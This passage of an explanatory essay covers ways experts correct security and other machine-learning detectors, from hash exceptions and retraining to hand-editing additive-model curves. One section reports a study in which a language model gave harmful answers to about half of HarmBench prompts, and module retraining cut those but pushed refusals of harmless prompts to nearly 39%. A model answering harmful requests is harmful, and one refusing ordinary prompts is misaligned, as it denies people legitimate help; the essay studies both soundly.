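They judged the report's verdict accurate in 53% of the answers and inaccurate in 17%, and were unsure in the other 30%. For confirmed malware, they agreed in 56% of the answers that the report had identified the malicious functions, noted in 16% that it had missed important ones, and were unsure in 28%. About a third found most of the flagged code useful but some of it misleading. The reviewers don't seem to have lacked confidence in general, since they rated their confidence in their own assessment at 4 or 5 out of 5 in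 24 of the 31 reviews. They rated the basic information about the app the most useful part of the report, at 4.83 out of 5, and the detailed analyses at 3.69.

In Zhang and colleagues' own test on 100 apps, TraceRAG classified 96% correctly, measured against labels they had updated. The specialists saw a different selection of apps, so the two results aren't directly comparable. TraceRAG ran on o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, and newer models are far better, so its reports would probably be better today. But better reports wouldn't necessarily be easier to check, and a specialist who can't tell whether a verdict is right has no basis for correcting it.

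### Does it show what to change?

Subasi and colleagues ask how it helps an analyst to learn that the top features are, say, the minimum idle time and the spread of packet lengths. Their question is about what to do after an attack, but it applies equally to correcting the detector.

The designers can easily correct the model's use of start time in CTU-13 by removing the feature, since no detector should use it. Another error in the same case was harder to correct. The model let through a malicious connection to port 3389, which people use to control a computer remotely. Attackers often target this port, so Nadeem and colleagues expected it to raise suspicion, but SHAP showed it pushing the score strongly towards "harmless". They had to go back to the training data to find out why, and found that in CTU-13 mostly harmless machines used that port. Removing the feature would throw away useful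 evidence, and making the port count as suspicious might flag the IT department whenever it repaired a laptop remotely. More representative training data would deal with the cause, but experts can't tell that from SHAP's list alone.

The payroll program is an even harder case. If the explanation were perfect, the analyst would understand every item in it and none would be spurious. But the detector has no feature that records that her own firm wrote the file. She might respond to the explanation by reducing the weight of a missing signature, when she only needs to release one file.

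Counterfactual explanations come closer to recommending an action. They describe a change to the item that would reverse the verdict, such as "this file would have passed if it had a signature". The edges that PROVX suggests removing are an example. Subasi and colleagues recommend that researchers use counterfactuals, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* describes them as well suited to analysts because they suggest what to investigate. An analyst can ask whether a signature should make that much difference, but the suggested change is to the file, and she still has to work out what it implies for the model. Nadeem and colleagues also cite a proof that any method whose counterfactuals stay stable under small changes will, for some inputs, suggest changes that don't reverse the verdict, although such inputs may never come up in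 practice.

A glass-box model gives an expert more information to base a correction on. Nadeem and colleagues also trained a decision tree with only nine nodes on CTU-13, and its reliance on the start time and source port was plainly visible. Anyone can follow a connection down the tree, find the cut-off that determined its classification and predict how the tree will classify the next one. The SHAP and LIME lists don't allow such predictions, because knowing that a state code of 54 added 0.23 to one score doesn't tell an expert what effect a code of 53 would have.

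For this reason, among others, they argue for building interpretable models from the start. They expect this to reduce accuracy less in security than in other fields, partly because spurious features are so common there. But in their own results, the loss was much larger without the spurious features. With those features included, the tree's balanced accuracy was 83.6%, less than three points below the boosted trees. Without them, it fell to 58.1%, more than sixteen points below the boosted trees and not far above guessing. A larger tree might close some of that gap, but it would also be harder to read.

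## What happens inside a detector when a correction is applied?

An analyst who corrects one file often changes the scores of other files too. Which ones depends on what they have in common with that file inside the detector. A small invented detector makes this easy to see. It adds up three features, each either present or absent, and flags any file that scores above 0:

score = −4 + 3 (if unsigned) + 2 (if from a rare domain) + 1.5 (if packed)

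The payroll program's installer is unsigned and comes from a rare domain. It scores 1, so the detector flags it.

### Overriding the verdict or adding an exception

If the analyst releases the installer, its score is still 1, and a second accountant who downloads it tomorrow will set off the same alert. An exception prevents that. The software keeps a list of hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's bytes) and releases any file on the list, whatever it scores. In terms of the formula, an exception is one more feature with a very large negative weight:

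score = −4 + 3 (if unsigned) + 2 (if from a rare domain) + 1.5 (if packed) − 100 (if this exact installer)

The last term is zero for every other file, so the exception has no side effects.

The hash also distinguishes files that the original features can't. Malware that is unsigned and comes from a rare domain, but isn't packed, has the same original features as the installer, so the original formula has to give both the same score.

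Version 2 of the installer will have a different hash, so the detector will flag it again. The analyst could instead exempt everything on the firm's server, which would cover version 2 but also anything an intruder put there.

### Adding a stored example

Some detectors store examples and judge each new item by comparing it with them. Adding an item to the stored examples works like making an exception for it, but also affects how the detector judges similar items.

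Karbab (2026), in *AsmRAG*, describes a malware detector of this kind. It compares functions, the small routines that make up a program:

1. AsmRAG splits the program into functions and discards those that come from standard software libraries.
2. A language model converts each remaining function into 4,096 numbers, so that functions that do the same thing get similar numbers even if the instructions differ.
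3. AsmRAG looks up the most similar functions in its store, where each one has a label: harmless, or the name of a malware family.
4. It gives the function a score and flags it if the score is above 0.70.
5. It calls the whole program malicious if it has flagged more than 15% of the functions.

The score in step 4 is a weighted vote:

function score = (total similarity of the malicious neighbours) / (total similarity of all the neighbours)

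AsmRAG then shows the analyst the flagged function that is most typical of the malware family, alongside its closest match in the store and a written explanation. If she confirms the detection, AsmRAG adds the function to the store under that family's name and uses the new entry from the next look-up, without retraining.

In an invented example, a function has five neighbours, each with a similarity of 0.8, and three of them are malicious. The function scores 0.6, so AsmRAG doesn't flag it. An analyst then confirms that a near-copy of the function is malicious. The near-copy has a similarity of 0.98 and displaces one of the harmless neighbours. The score rises to 3.38/4.18, or 0.81, and AsmRAG flags the function. The score of a harmless function in the same neighbourhood would rise in the same way.

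The detector correctly classified 96.5% of programs that first appeared at least a year after those in its store, compared with 93.2% for boosted trees trained on ordinary file features. Its performance also declined more slowly over the roughly 18 months that the test programs spanned. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.968 to 0.951, while that of the boosted trees fell from 0.948 to 0.905.

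But Karbab doesn't measure the effect of the analysts' additions, and there are two reasons to expect less from them than from the detector as a whole. The procedure covers only detections that the analyst confirms, so it reinforces correct verdicts and does nothing to correct a false alarm like the payroll installer. AsmRAG also picks the function that known malware already surrounds most densely, when storing an unusual function would probably improve the detector more.

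### How a stored example can make other verdicts worse

*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) provides the missing measurements from industrial inspection. It studies PatchCore, a detector that looks for defects in photographs of products. PatchCore divides each photograph into 784 patches and compares them with a memory bank, a store of patches from defect-free products. It averages each patch's distances to the nine nearest stored patches and uses the largest average as the photograph's score, so a single strange patch is enough to flag the product.

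When an inspector marks a flagged product as normal, the basic method adds all 784 of its patches to the bank. Adding patches can only make the nine nearest stored patches closer or leave their distances unchanged. So until the bank reaches its size limit, each correction lowers every photograph's score or leaves it unchanged, even if the photograph shows a defective product. The correction helps only if scores fall further for normal products than for defective ones.

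Whether corrections improve detection depends on how much the detector's bank of stored patches already covers. Abbas and colleagues measured the improvement with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen defective product scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one (0.5 is guessing). The bank for toothbrushes held only 470 patches, so one correction more than doubled its size. AUROC rose from 0.826 to 0.972 after about 13 reviews, and almost all of the gain came from one or two of them.

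Detection got worse on average for six of the 15 product types, four of them by a statistically significant amount. The largest drop was for grids, from 0.866 to 0.819. Abbas and colleagues attribute these losses to duplication, explaining that the banks already covered most of what normal products look like, so the new patches added little and changed decisions that had been right.

All these figures come from photographs that nobody had corrected. An inspector might not have noticed that some product types were getting worse, because AUROC on the photographs under review kept rising even for those types. It rose partly because the bank now contained copies of the same photographs.

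To address this, the researchers added only patches that differed enough from everything already in the bank. The cut-off was the median distance between the bank and normal patches from the photographs under review. For tiles, an average of 65 out of 784 patches were added per correction. Only grids still got significantly worse, by 0.031, and the improvement for toothbrushes shrank from 0.146 to 0.101. When the researchers started from a nearly empty bank, built from ten photographs, no product type got significantly worse and 12 of the 15 improved.

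Correcting missed defects was much harder. The method removed the five stored patches nearest to a suspicious part of the missed product, which did not help with toothbrushes. In a single earlier run, the researchers instead targeted the patch that had set the score, and AUROC fell from 0.811 to about 0.55. The stored patches that had hidden the defect also made normal toothbrushes look normal. Adding a second bank of known defects lowered AUROC by 0.226 for pills and 0.299 for screws, and made no clear difference for cables.

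The study simulated its inspectors' feedback using the true labels, which meant it was always correct. This feedback still made the unfiltered method worse on four product types.

### Relabelling the file and retraining

Relabelling the payroll installer as harmless has no effect until the designers next train the detector. Training programs usually fit a weighted sum like the one above in many small steps, each of which adjusts the weights for one example or a few:

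new weight = old weight + step size × (label − predicted probability) × feature

The label is 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless, and each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The starting value of −4 changes in the same way, as if it belonged to a feature that every file has.

The installer's score of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.73. With a step size of 0.5, the starting value and the weights for "unsigned" and "rare domain" each fall by about 0.37. The installer now scores −0.1, so the detector lets it through. But the starting value and the "unsigned" weight also count toward the score of malware that is unsigned and packed. That score falls from 0.5 to −0.23, so the detector misses the malware.

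In a real training run, that malware would also be among the examples. A step on the malware raises the starting value and the weights for "unsigned" and "packed", which brings the installer back up to about 0.46. If the program keeps alternating between the two files, it eventually gets both right by relying less on the rare domain and more on the packing.

Now suppose the training data also include 500 malicious files that are unsigned, unpacked and from rare domains. No choice of weights can separate them from the installer, and 500 examples outweigh one, so the detector will keep flagging the installer even though its label is now correct. The designers could count the installer a thousand times, but the detector would then let through all 500 malicious files.

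Retraining helps protect the detector's other verdicts because every other labelled example also influences the result. Narrower corrections don't need this protection, and hand edits lack it. The drawback is that the analyst's correction may not work.

### Changing a weight by hand

The analyst could skip the training and cut the weight for "unsigned" from 3 to 1.5. The installer then scores −0.5. The right-hand column of this table shows what happens if she also tries to repair the damage by raising the weight for "packed" from 1.5 to 3.

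| File | Original score | "Unsigned" cut to 1.5 | "Packed" also raised to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll installer (unsigned, rare domain) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Malware (unsigned, packed) | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Malware (unsigned, rare domain, packed) | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Harmless program (signed, rare domain, packed) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Lowering the weight stops the false alarm on the installer, but the detector then misses the unsigned, packed malware. Raising the other weight lets the detector catch the malware again, but causes a new false alarm on a signed program unrelated to the original mistake.

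Any cut to the weight for "unsigned" that clears the installer also clears the malware, because the cut must be at least 1 and the malware is only 0.5 above the threshold. If the weight for "rare domain" were cut by 1 instead, the detector would still catch this malware but would miss any malware with the same features as the installer.

The analyst can at least work out the side effects exactly, because the model is a simple sum. Cutting the weight by 1.5 reverses the verdict on every unsigned file that used to score above 0 and no higher than 1.5, and on no others. Anyone with labelled files and their scores could list the affected ones in seconds. The same is true of generalised additive models, which replace each weight with a curve that an expert can adjust in one part without changing the rest.

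### Letting the analyst's labels move the weights

In *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection*, Das, Wong and colleagues (2017) developed a method in which an analyst only labels items and the software works out how to change the weights.

The detector is an isolation forest, which looks for unusual items and can start without labelled examples. Each of its 100 trees repeatedly splits a sample of the data, picking a feature and a cut-off at random each time, until every item is alone. An unusual item is alone after a few splits, while an item in a dense cluster needs many.

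Every node in every tree starts with a weight of −1. Das and colleagues describe an item's score as the sum of the weights of the nodes it passes through in each tree, averaged over the trees. Higher scores are more suspicious. An item that is usually alone after four nodes scores about −4, and one that needs twelve scores about −12.

The feedback works as a loop:

1. The software shows the analyst the highest-scoring item that she hasn't labelled yet.
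2. She labels it an anomaly or "nominal", meaning ordinary.
3. The software notes the score that separates the top 3% of items from the rest; call it q.
4. It searches for node weights that put the labelled anomalies above q and the labelled ordinary items below it, without moving far from the starting weights.
5. It ranks everything again with the new weights and returns to step 1.

In step 4, the software makes this quantity as small as possible:

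100 × (average shortfall of labelled anomalies below q) + (average excess of labelled ordinary items above q) + (squared distance of the weights from their starting values)

The factor of 100 penalizes pushing down a confirmed anomaly far more than leaving a false alarm near the top. The full formula has two more terms, with a weight of 0.001, that make the same comparisons with the item at the 3% mark after it has been rescored. The trees and their cut-offs never change.

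Labeling one item a false alarm also lowers the scores of other items. Suppose the false alarm passes through five nodes in each of the 100 trees, 500 in all. The penalty for its high score lowers the weights of those 500 nodes equally. If another item passes through 300 of them, its score falls 60% as far. Every item passes through the 100 nodes at the tops of the trees, so that part of the change lowers all the scores equally and doesn't affect the ranking. The rest lowers the scores of the items that most resemble the false alarm.

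Das and colleagues tested the method on eight public datasets, with 60 or 100 labels for each. Compared with using no feedback, feedback never reduced the number of true anomalies the analyst found, usually increased it significantly and sometimes doubled it. A variant that changed only the weights of the nodes at the ends of the branches did almost as well. Far fewer items share those nodes, so changing their weights should have fewer side effects.

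A program simulated the analyst and gave the true label each time. Only one of the eight datasets concerned security. It contained about 63,000 network connections, of which 3.8% were attacks. The other datasets included data on thyroid patients, yeast proteins and abalone.

The measure can also miss attacks because it counts only the anomalies that reach the analyst, and the method deliberately shows her fewer items from regions where she has reported false alarms. If a new kind of attack resembled one of those false alarms, it would rank lower, and she would probably never see or label it.

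Sometimes the analyst wants a correction to have a wide effect. Das, Islam and colleagues (2024) extended the method to continuous streams of data. In *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery*, they give the example of a detector that tracks how many bytes a server transfers, how many addresses it contacts and how many people log in outside office hours. Once staff start working from home, late logins become a weak sign of trouble on every server. Lowering their importance everywhere would then be better than adding exceptions one by one.

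### Why one weight in a neural network serves many inputs

In the weighted sum, the weight for "unsigned" applies only to that feature, so it is easy to tell which files it affects. A weight inside a neural network feeds a unit whose output passes to many other units, so its effect also depends on the file's other features.

One unit in a malware detector might respond to signs that a file is an installer. Later layers might use its output to raise the score of files from rare domains, because attackers often disguise malware as installers, and to lower the score of packed files, because ordinary installers are often packed too. An analyst who weakened this unit would stop the detector from flagging the payroll installer. She would also remove the allowance for packed installers from well-known firms, and the detector would start to flag them. She could not have told from the weight alone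 that her edit would raise some scores while lowering others.

Real networks can be harder to edit than this, because many units have no description as simple as "installer". Researchers usually think that a single unit, or neuron, responds to several unrelated things, and that a concept is spread over many neurons. They therefore often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first network's internal values as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. People find these features much easier to interpret than the raw values.

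### Switching off features inside a network

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, turned this into a correction method called SHIFT. The software traces which internal features lead to the classifier's output. A person reads through them, decides which are irrelevant to the task, and switches those off by setting their values to zero. This improved the classifier's performance on inputs unlike its training data.

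*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, illustrates this kind of correction with a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a text. If the classifier relies on gender to tell doctors from nurses, an expert can find the feature that responds to feminine pronouns and remove it. She needs to know that pronouns are irrelevant to the profession, but she doesn't need new training data.

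The closest equivalent in security would be an expert switching off an internal feature after recognising that it responds to "QQSV", the compiler's trace that misled the malware detectors in Mohammed and Zhang's study. Since the feature is active for only some files, the others would keep their scores, which is an advantage over changing an ordinary weight. However, every file that contains the trace would get a new score, even if the old one was right.

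Later work has made the approach faster and extended it to images. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) ranks the features by their estimated link to the predicted profession, and people again pick out the ones related to gender and set them to zero. Its method, CircuitLasso, needs fewer features than SHIFT and much less computing time, especially for large models. It can also retrain the final classifier on the remaining features.

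*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) looked at seven kinds of object that an image classifier recognised partly by irrelevant clues, such as graffiti. For each kind, the researchers found the feature responsible by examining a single photograph. Switching it off reduced the classifier's reliance on the clue across all photographs of that kind of object, almost as well as an existing method designed for the purpose. A correction based on one photograph can therefore affect others, usefully or harmfully, because the network uses the same feature for all of them.

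Switching off several features at once seems riskier. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work on making language models forget particular topics, in which setting features to zero was ineffective. Changing many features together removed the topics, but the side effects were at least as large as those of older techniques. The paper also warns of a "whac-a-mole" problem, in which reducing one bias strengthens another. Setting features to zero may have worked for SHIFT because ignoring an irrelevant clue is a different task from forgetting a topic.

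Editing a feature or a neuron can have side effects even when we know exactly what it responds to. The hypothetical installer unit had only one function, yet editing it affected two groups of files in opposite directions. A neuron that responded only to missing signatures would have the same problem as the "unsigned" weight in the table.

### A side effect that grew with the edit

In *Game-Theoretic Data Allocation for Expert Specialization and Routing*, Lovett, Lim and Vosoughi (2026) measured the side effects of editing larger parts of a network. They attached seven modules to a small language model. Each module is a small set of extra weights that handles particular kinds of prompt, and a fixed rule sets how much each contributes to an answer. The training data included unsafe answers, so the model gave harmful answers to about half of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful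 prompts.

Because the rule is fixed, the researchers could trace the harmful answers to one of the seven modules, which handled 94% of the HarmBench prompts. They retrained that module on safe answers and left the other six alone, then repeated the experiment with more modules. Retraining a module is a broader edit than setting a weight by hand, but in both cases we still have to ask what else changes.

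| Modules retrained | Harmful answers on HarmBench | Unsafe prompts answered in a second test | Safe prompts refused in that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 95.0% | 0.4% |
| One | 1.6% | 81.9% | 6.8% |
| Two | 1.6% | 12.1% | 30.9% |
| Three | 0% | 10.6% | 32.6% |
| All seven | 0% | 5.5% | 36.9% |

The second test, XSTest, mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. Retraining one module nearly eliminated harmful answers on HarmBench, with modest side effects. Retraining another didn't change the HarmBench results, but it sharply reduced unsafe answers on XSTest and more than quadrupled refusals of safe prompts. The safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest are similar, so they probably reach the same module, which then learned to refuse both.

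Lovett and colleagues repeated the study with a different data split. Retraining three modules cut harmful answers on HarmBench from 59.8% to 4.6%, but refusals of safe prompts, a language model's equivalent of false positives, rose from 0.8% to 38.8%.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because each row of the table comes from a single training run and the researchers counted refusals by matching words in the answers. They consider this method good enough only for the direction and rough size of the effect. But the increase is large and appeared in both versions of the study.

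The choice of module also mattered. When the researchers retrained the module for privacy questions on the same safe answers, the share of harmful answers on HarmBench fell only from 50.8% to 50.3%, because the harmful prompts still went to the unchanged module.

A general test of ability would not have revealed the side effect. The model's score for following instructions barely changed, from 0.309 before the edits to 0.301 after the researchers had retrained three modules. They found the extra refusals only because they also tested the model on harmless prompts that look like harmful ones. For the payroll installer, the equivalent test would use malware that looks like in-house software.

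## What happened when experts edited weights by hand?

In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) present GAM Changer, a visual tool that lets experts edit the weights of a glass-box model by reshaping curves. They tried it on two medical models and a loan model. None of their cases involves security, though the editing would work the same way on a malware detector that uses the same type of model.

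### One curve per feature

The tool edits generalised additive models, or GAMs, which have a curve for each feature where the payroll example had a single weight:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each f turns the value of one feature into a contribution to the score, and b is again the starting value. A temperature curve can raise a patient's predicted risk at both low and high temperatures, which a single weight can't do.

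Each curve in Wang and colleagues' medical models is a series of flat steps. The training program divides each feature's range into at most 256 intervals, called bins, and gives each bin a weight, which is its contribution to the patient's score. Experts edit these weights. If an expert lowers the weight for 96°F by 0.3, every patient with that temperature scores 0.3 less, whatever their other features, and no other patient's score changes. The effect on the predicted probability depends on the rest of the score. A patient at 50% drops to about 43%, while one at 1.8% drops to about 1.3%.

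An expert can therefore edit one curve without changing the others, but the others may still contain part of the effect she wants to remove. *InterpretML* (2019) explains that the software of the same name, which produced these models, builds the curves in very small steps, rotating through the features one at a time. As a result, overlapping features end up sharing an effect. One of the medical models has both a temperature curve and a weight for the word "fever" in the patient's recorded complaint, so deleting the curve would leave some of a fever's effect in place.

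Both medical models also contain ten terms that each depend on a pair of features. Editing the temperature curve doesn't change any pair term that involves temperature, so an odd pattern could remain there. GAM Changer can display these terms, but the edits Wang and colleagues describe all concern single features.

### The editing tools

The user selects part of a curve and picks a tool. This table uses invented values to show how the main tools would change five neighbouring steps, assuming each bin holds the same number of patients.

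| Tool | Contributions of the five steps |
|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 |
| Interpolate: draw a straight line from the first step to the last | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Flatten: set every step to the value at one end | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| Force a steady rise | 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.9 |
| Delete: remove the feature's effect in this region | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The tool for making a curve rise steadily uses isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never falls and gives more influence to bins with more patients. It changes the curve far less than replacing it with a straight line does. Deleting part of a curve sets its contribution to zero, which is the feature's average contribution because GAM Changer centres each curve on zero. Users can also drag steps up and down.

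### Editing a sepsis model

A physician on Wang and colleagues' team had trained a model on records of 26,564 children from a large hospital. The model uses seven measurements and 83 keywords in the recorded complaint to predict whether a child will receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its AUC (also called AUROC) on test data was 0.865, which is the chance that it scores a treated child higher than an untreated one.

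The physician loaded the model with 5,000 random training examples and made the edits after discussing them with three other researchers on a video call. The temperature curve had a sensible U shape overall, since both fever and an abnormally low temperature can be signs of sepsis. The physician changed it in three places:

- The risk peaked around 96°F. There is no physiological reason for a child at 96°F to be in more danger than one at 95°F, so the physician interpolated from 95 to 96.5°F.
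- The risk dipped between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors had waited to see whether drugs would bring the fever down, which delayed treatment beyond the period that the model covers. The physician flattened the dip because it could make these children look healthier than they were.
- Several small dips appeared between 104 and 105.5°F. The physician forced a steady rise so that no child would miss care by falling into one of them.

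"Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer," the physician said.

The physician's knowledge also affected the choice of tool. The predicted risk fluctuated as children's breathing rate rose above normal for their age. A straight line would have removed the fluctuations, but also a plateau between 8 and 28 extra breaths a minute. Children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe at these rates, and few of them need treatment for sepsis. The physician kept the plateau by instead preventing the risk from falling as the breathing rate rose.

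For blood pressure, the physician knowingly accepted more false positives. The predicted risk fell at very low readings, but only 19 of the 5,000 children in the sample were more than 20 points below normal for their age, and many of these readings were probably errors. The physician still raised the predicted risk there, because missing a case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm. A security analyst who already gets 1,000 false alarms a day could not accept more as readily.

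The edit at 103–104°F is hard to check against data. The labels record whether a child received treatment, so if doctors did delay treatment, the dip accurately describes what they did. Removing the dip should make the model slightly worse at predicting the labels, even if it makes the model safer. A malware analyst who disagrees with the antivirus products that labelled her test files would have the same problem, because her correction would count as a mistake on the test.

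### Editing a pneumonia model

The second medical model predicts whether a patient will die of pneumonia. Its designers trained it on data from 14,199 patients, using 46 features for each, and its AUC on test data was 0.853. This time a machine learning researcher made the edits, after discussing them with a physician and two other researchers.

Predicted risk rose with age until about 100 and then fell sharply, to the level of patients decades younger. The sample contained few people that old, and people who live that long may have unusually good genes. The physicians worried that a hospital using the model would deny care to very old patients who needed it, so the researcher set the predicted risk for these patients to that of slightly younger ones.

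GAM Changer showed that this edit affected 28 patients in the sample of 5,000. The model now wrongly predicted death for two of them, which accounts for the entire 0.0004 drop in overall accuracy (2/5,000). Even if the edit had turned 28 correct predictions into wrong ones, accuracy would have fallen by only 0.0056. Overall accuracy is therefore nearly useless for judging an edit this narrow, and the result for the affected group, two new mistakes among 28 patients, is much more informative.

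The researcher also smoothed a jump in the predicted chance of death, which rose by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87. They interpolated from 81 to 87 to spread the increase over several years.

The model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, probably because hospitals had treated them earlier and more intensively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might then withhold the care that had kept them alive. The researcher deleted this effect, which set asthma's contribution to these patients' predicted risk to the average.

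Wang and colleagues call this a conservative edit because asthma might increase the risk, and say further experiments are needed to find the right value. The expert could tell that the curve was wrong for deciding admissions, but not what it should be. Similarly, if the payroll analyst decided that a weight of 3 for a missing signature was too high, she still wouldn't know whether to lower it to 2 or 1.5.

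### Protections against a bad edit

GAM Changer recalculates accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUC after every edit, and shows how many predictions for each class are right and wrong. Users can view these figures for all examples, for those in the selected part of the curve, or for those in one category, such as women.

Another panel compares the people in the selected region with everyone else. When the researcher edited the curve for the oldest pneumonia patients, the panel showed that a disproportionate number of them were women. A version for security classifiers could show that most of the files affected by an edit came from one country or one software firm.

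The tool also saves every edit with a timestamp, an identifier and a note that the user can expand to explain the reason for the edit. Users can undo edits or return to any earlier version, which few of the visual tools in Xing and colleagues' survey allow. They must review and confirm every edit before saving the model.

These protections would catch many accidents. If the payroll analyst cut the weight for "unsigned", she could see from the figures for the selected files whether the detector now missed any malware in her sample. But she could still save the edit, because users confirm their own edits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the tool isn't guaranteed to stop users from fitting the model too closely to their sample, adding a harmful bias or deliberately manipulating its predictions.

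The figures also don't measure how well the edited curves work for new patients. In both medical cases, the team checked the edits on 5,000 examples from the training data, and the model had already adapted to those patients. The sample code in Wang and colleagues' online instructions loads test data instead, which is better, but the test is no longer independent if an expert keeps adjusting a curve until the results look good.

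*Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) describes a better way to split the data for an additive model that finds severe storms in satellite images. The model trains on images from 2021 and 2022, experts consult images from 2023 while they edit, and the final test uses images from 2024. Splitting data by year would also suit malware detectors, which have to work on files that appear after their training.

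### Seven data scientists edit a loan model

Wang and colleagues also asked seven data scientists to try the tool for about an hour each. Four worked in finance, two in healthcare and one in media. The researchers recruited them through a GAM software library's online forum, and all of them already built GAMs at work. In the terms used here they were model designers rather than experts, so the study doesn't show whether a malware analyst with no experience building GAMs could use the tool safely.

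The seven participants edited a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. On a seven-point scale, their ratings of the tool averaged 6.14 for ease of use and 5.86 for ease of understanding, and all of them gave it 7 for enjoyment. They particularly liked being able to force an effect to rise steadily or delete it.

Many of them already had to correct strange patterns in their models, usually by removing features or retraining with different settings. Two mentioned an American rule that requires lenders to explain adverse decisions to applicants. A lender would struggle to explain a refusal if the model had counted a strength in the application against the applicant.

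The participants disagreed about what to do with one curve, which showed how an applicant's debt-to-income ratio affected the predicted chance of repayment. The chance rose as the ratio went from 0% to 3%, stayed level until 8%, and then fell. The researchers had suggested raising the low end, but five participants thought the curve made sense there, because people with almost no debt may have little experience of repaying loans.

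Two of those five raised the low end anyway. One wanted the curve to run in a single direction and expected other features, such as the number of open accounts, to reflect experience. The other didn't want to penalize people for having no debt. A third participant was reluctant to change the curve without asking finance experts, and a fourth kept its overall shape but smoothed out small bumps that looked like overfitting to noise in the training data.

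We learn more about hand editing from this disagreement than from the ratings. The five participants largely agreed on what the curve meant but still made different edits, partly because they wanted different things from the model. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the edited models on new applicants, so we can't tell from the study which edit was best.

One participant preferred retraining, which they considered more objective. Another used the tool to raise the low end but worried about careless users: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want." The edit history would record who had done this and when, but someone would have to read it to find out.

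The study gives good evidence that people who know GAMs like the tool and can operate it. It had no control group, so it can't show whether hand editing produces better models than retraining or leaving the model alone. The medical cases don't show this either, because the physicians belonged to the team that developed the tool, and Wang and colleagues reported no patient outcomes after the edits. They planned to adapt the sepsis model for use in a large hospital and monitor its performance there.

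### Are unexplained patterns usually noise?

Many of the physicians' edits removed bumps they couldn't explain. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026), a later study of stroke patients, suggests that such patterns are often noise. The language model GPT-6 Astra examined eight models, two of them additive, and listed every relationship that would not be expected from medical knowledge. The researchers then tested 601 of these relationships on patients who joined the trial later.

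Only 11% of the relationships held up, compared with 6% of randomly chosen ones and all 17 well-established ones. The test required a statistically clear effect, so it may have rejected some weak but real relationships. Physicians may also be surprised by different things than a language model is. Still, an expert who smooths out an unexplained bump will probably be removing noise, though she will occasionally remove a real effect if she smooths out every one.

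She is also likely to find many bumps. In Liu and Yang's study, GPT-6 Astra reported an average of 22.5 problems each time it examined an additive model, compared with 1.5 for a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum. Most of the reported problems were abrupt steps, which are unavoidable in a model made of step functions. Many were real but too small to meet the researchers' cut-off for a problem.

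Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, offer a way to check a bump before removing it. They point out that a model edited in GAM Changer has no guarantee of still performing well. Their method describes the whole set of models that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. If an expert asks for a curve outside that set, the software finds the model inside it whose weights are closest to her request:

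minimise (sum of squared differences from the requested weights), while keeping the model in the set

In a model for intensive care patients, the curve for a measure of lung function had a deep dip. Zhong and colleagues drew 10,000 near-optimal models and found the dip in 7,012 of them. In some of the others, the curve jumped upwards at the same point. Only about 0.01% of the data fell in that range, so they barely constrain the curve there, and an expert can reshape it with almost no loss of accuracy.

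A user asked to remove a jump in the blood pressure curve of a diabetes model. The resulting model fell outside the set of good models, defined in this example as those with a loss (prediction error plus a penalty for complexity) within 1% of the lowest. The closest good model still had a small jump.

This method pulls edits back towards the data, so it would protect a detector from an expert who is wrong. But it would also pull edits back towards any bias in the data. It would probably have hindered the asthma edit, because patients with asthma did have a lower death rate in the data.

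### An edit that made the test results worse

Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, measured how much larger edits reduced performance on examples held out of training. Their additive model predicts where the ground will spread sideways in an earthquake. They built it with data from 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, using five features and a term for each of the ten pairs of features.

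The model had learned that very shallow groundwater makes spreading less likely, which contradicts the physics. Only 21 sites in the training data had such shallow water, and the ground had spread at just two of them. The model also rated spreading as less likely where strong shaking occurred close to a river. Hsiao and colleagues replaced the curves for groundwater depth, shaking and distance from the river with ones that ran in the expected direction. In the three terms that combined these features, they replaced the parts that differed most from the new curves.

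| Result on test data | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| False positives, share of all sites | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| False negatives, share of all sites | 13.2% | 12.8% |

The edits corrected 56 wrong predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong. At one site only 90 metres from a river, the edits raised the term for shaking and river distance from −3.7 to +3.2. The original model had correctly predicted that the ground there would not spread, but the edited model predicted that it would.

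Hsiao and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy acceptable because the edited model's explanations agree with the physics. They suspect that the odd curves in the original model made up for missing information, such as the type of soil. This is plausible, but the edited model also lacks data on soil type, and the edits removed the patterns that stood in for it.

Those patterns might mislead the original model in a city with different soil, where the edited model could do better. All the test sites come from the same earthquake, so this benefit remains untested, though it is a reasonable guess. The harm was measured, and nearly doubling the false positives would be much more serious in a security classifier, where most alerts may already be wrong.

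### Additive models in security

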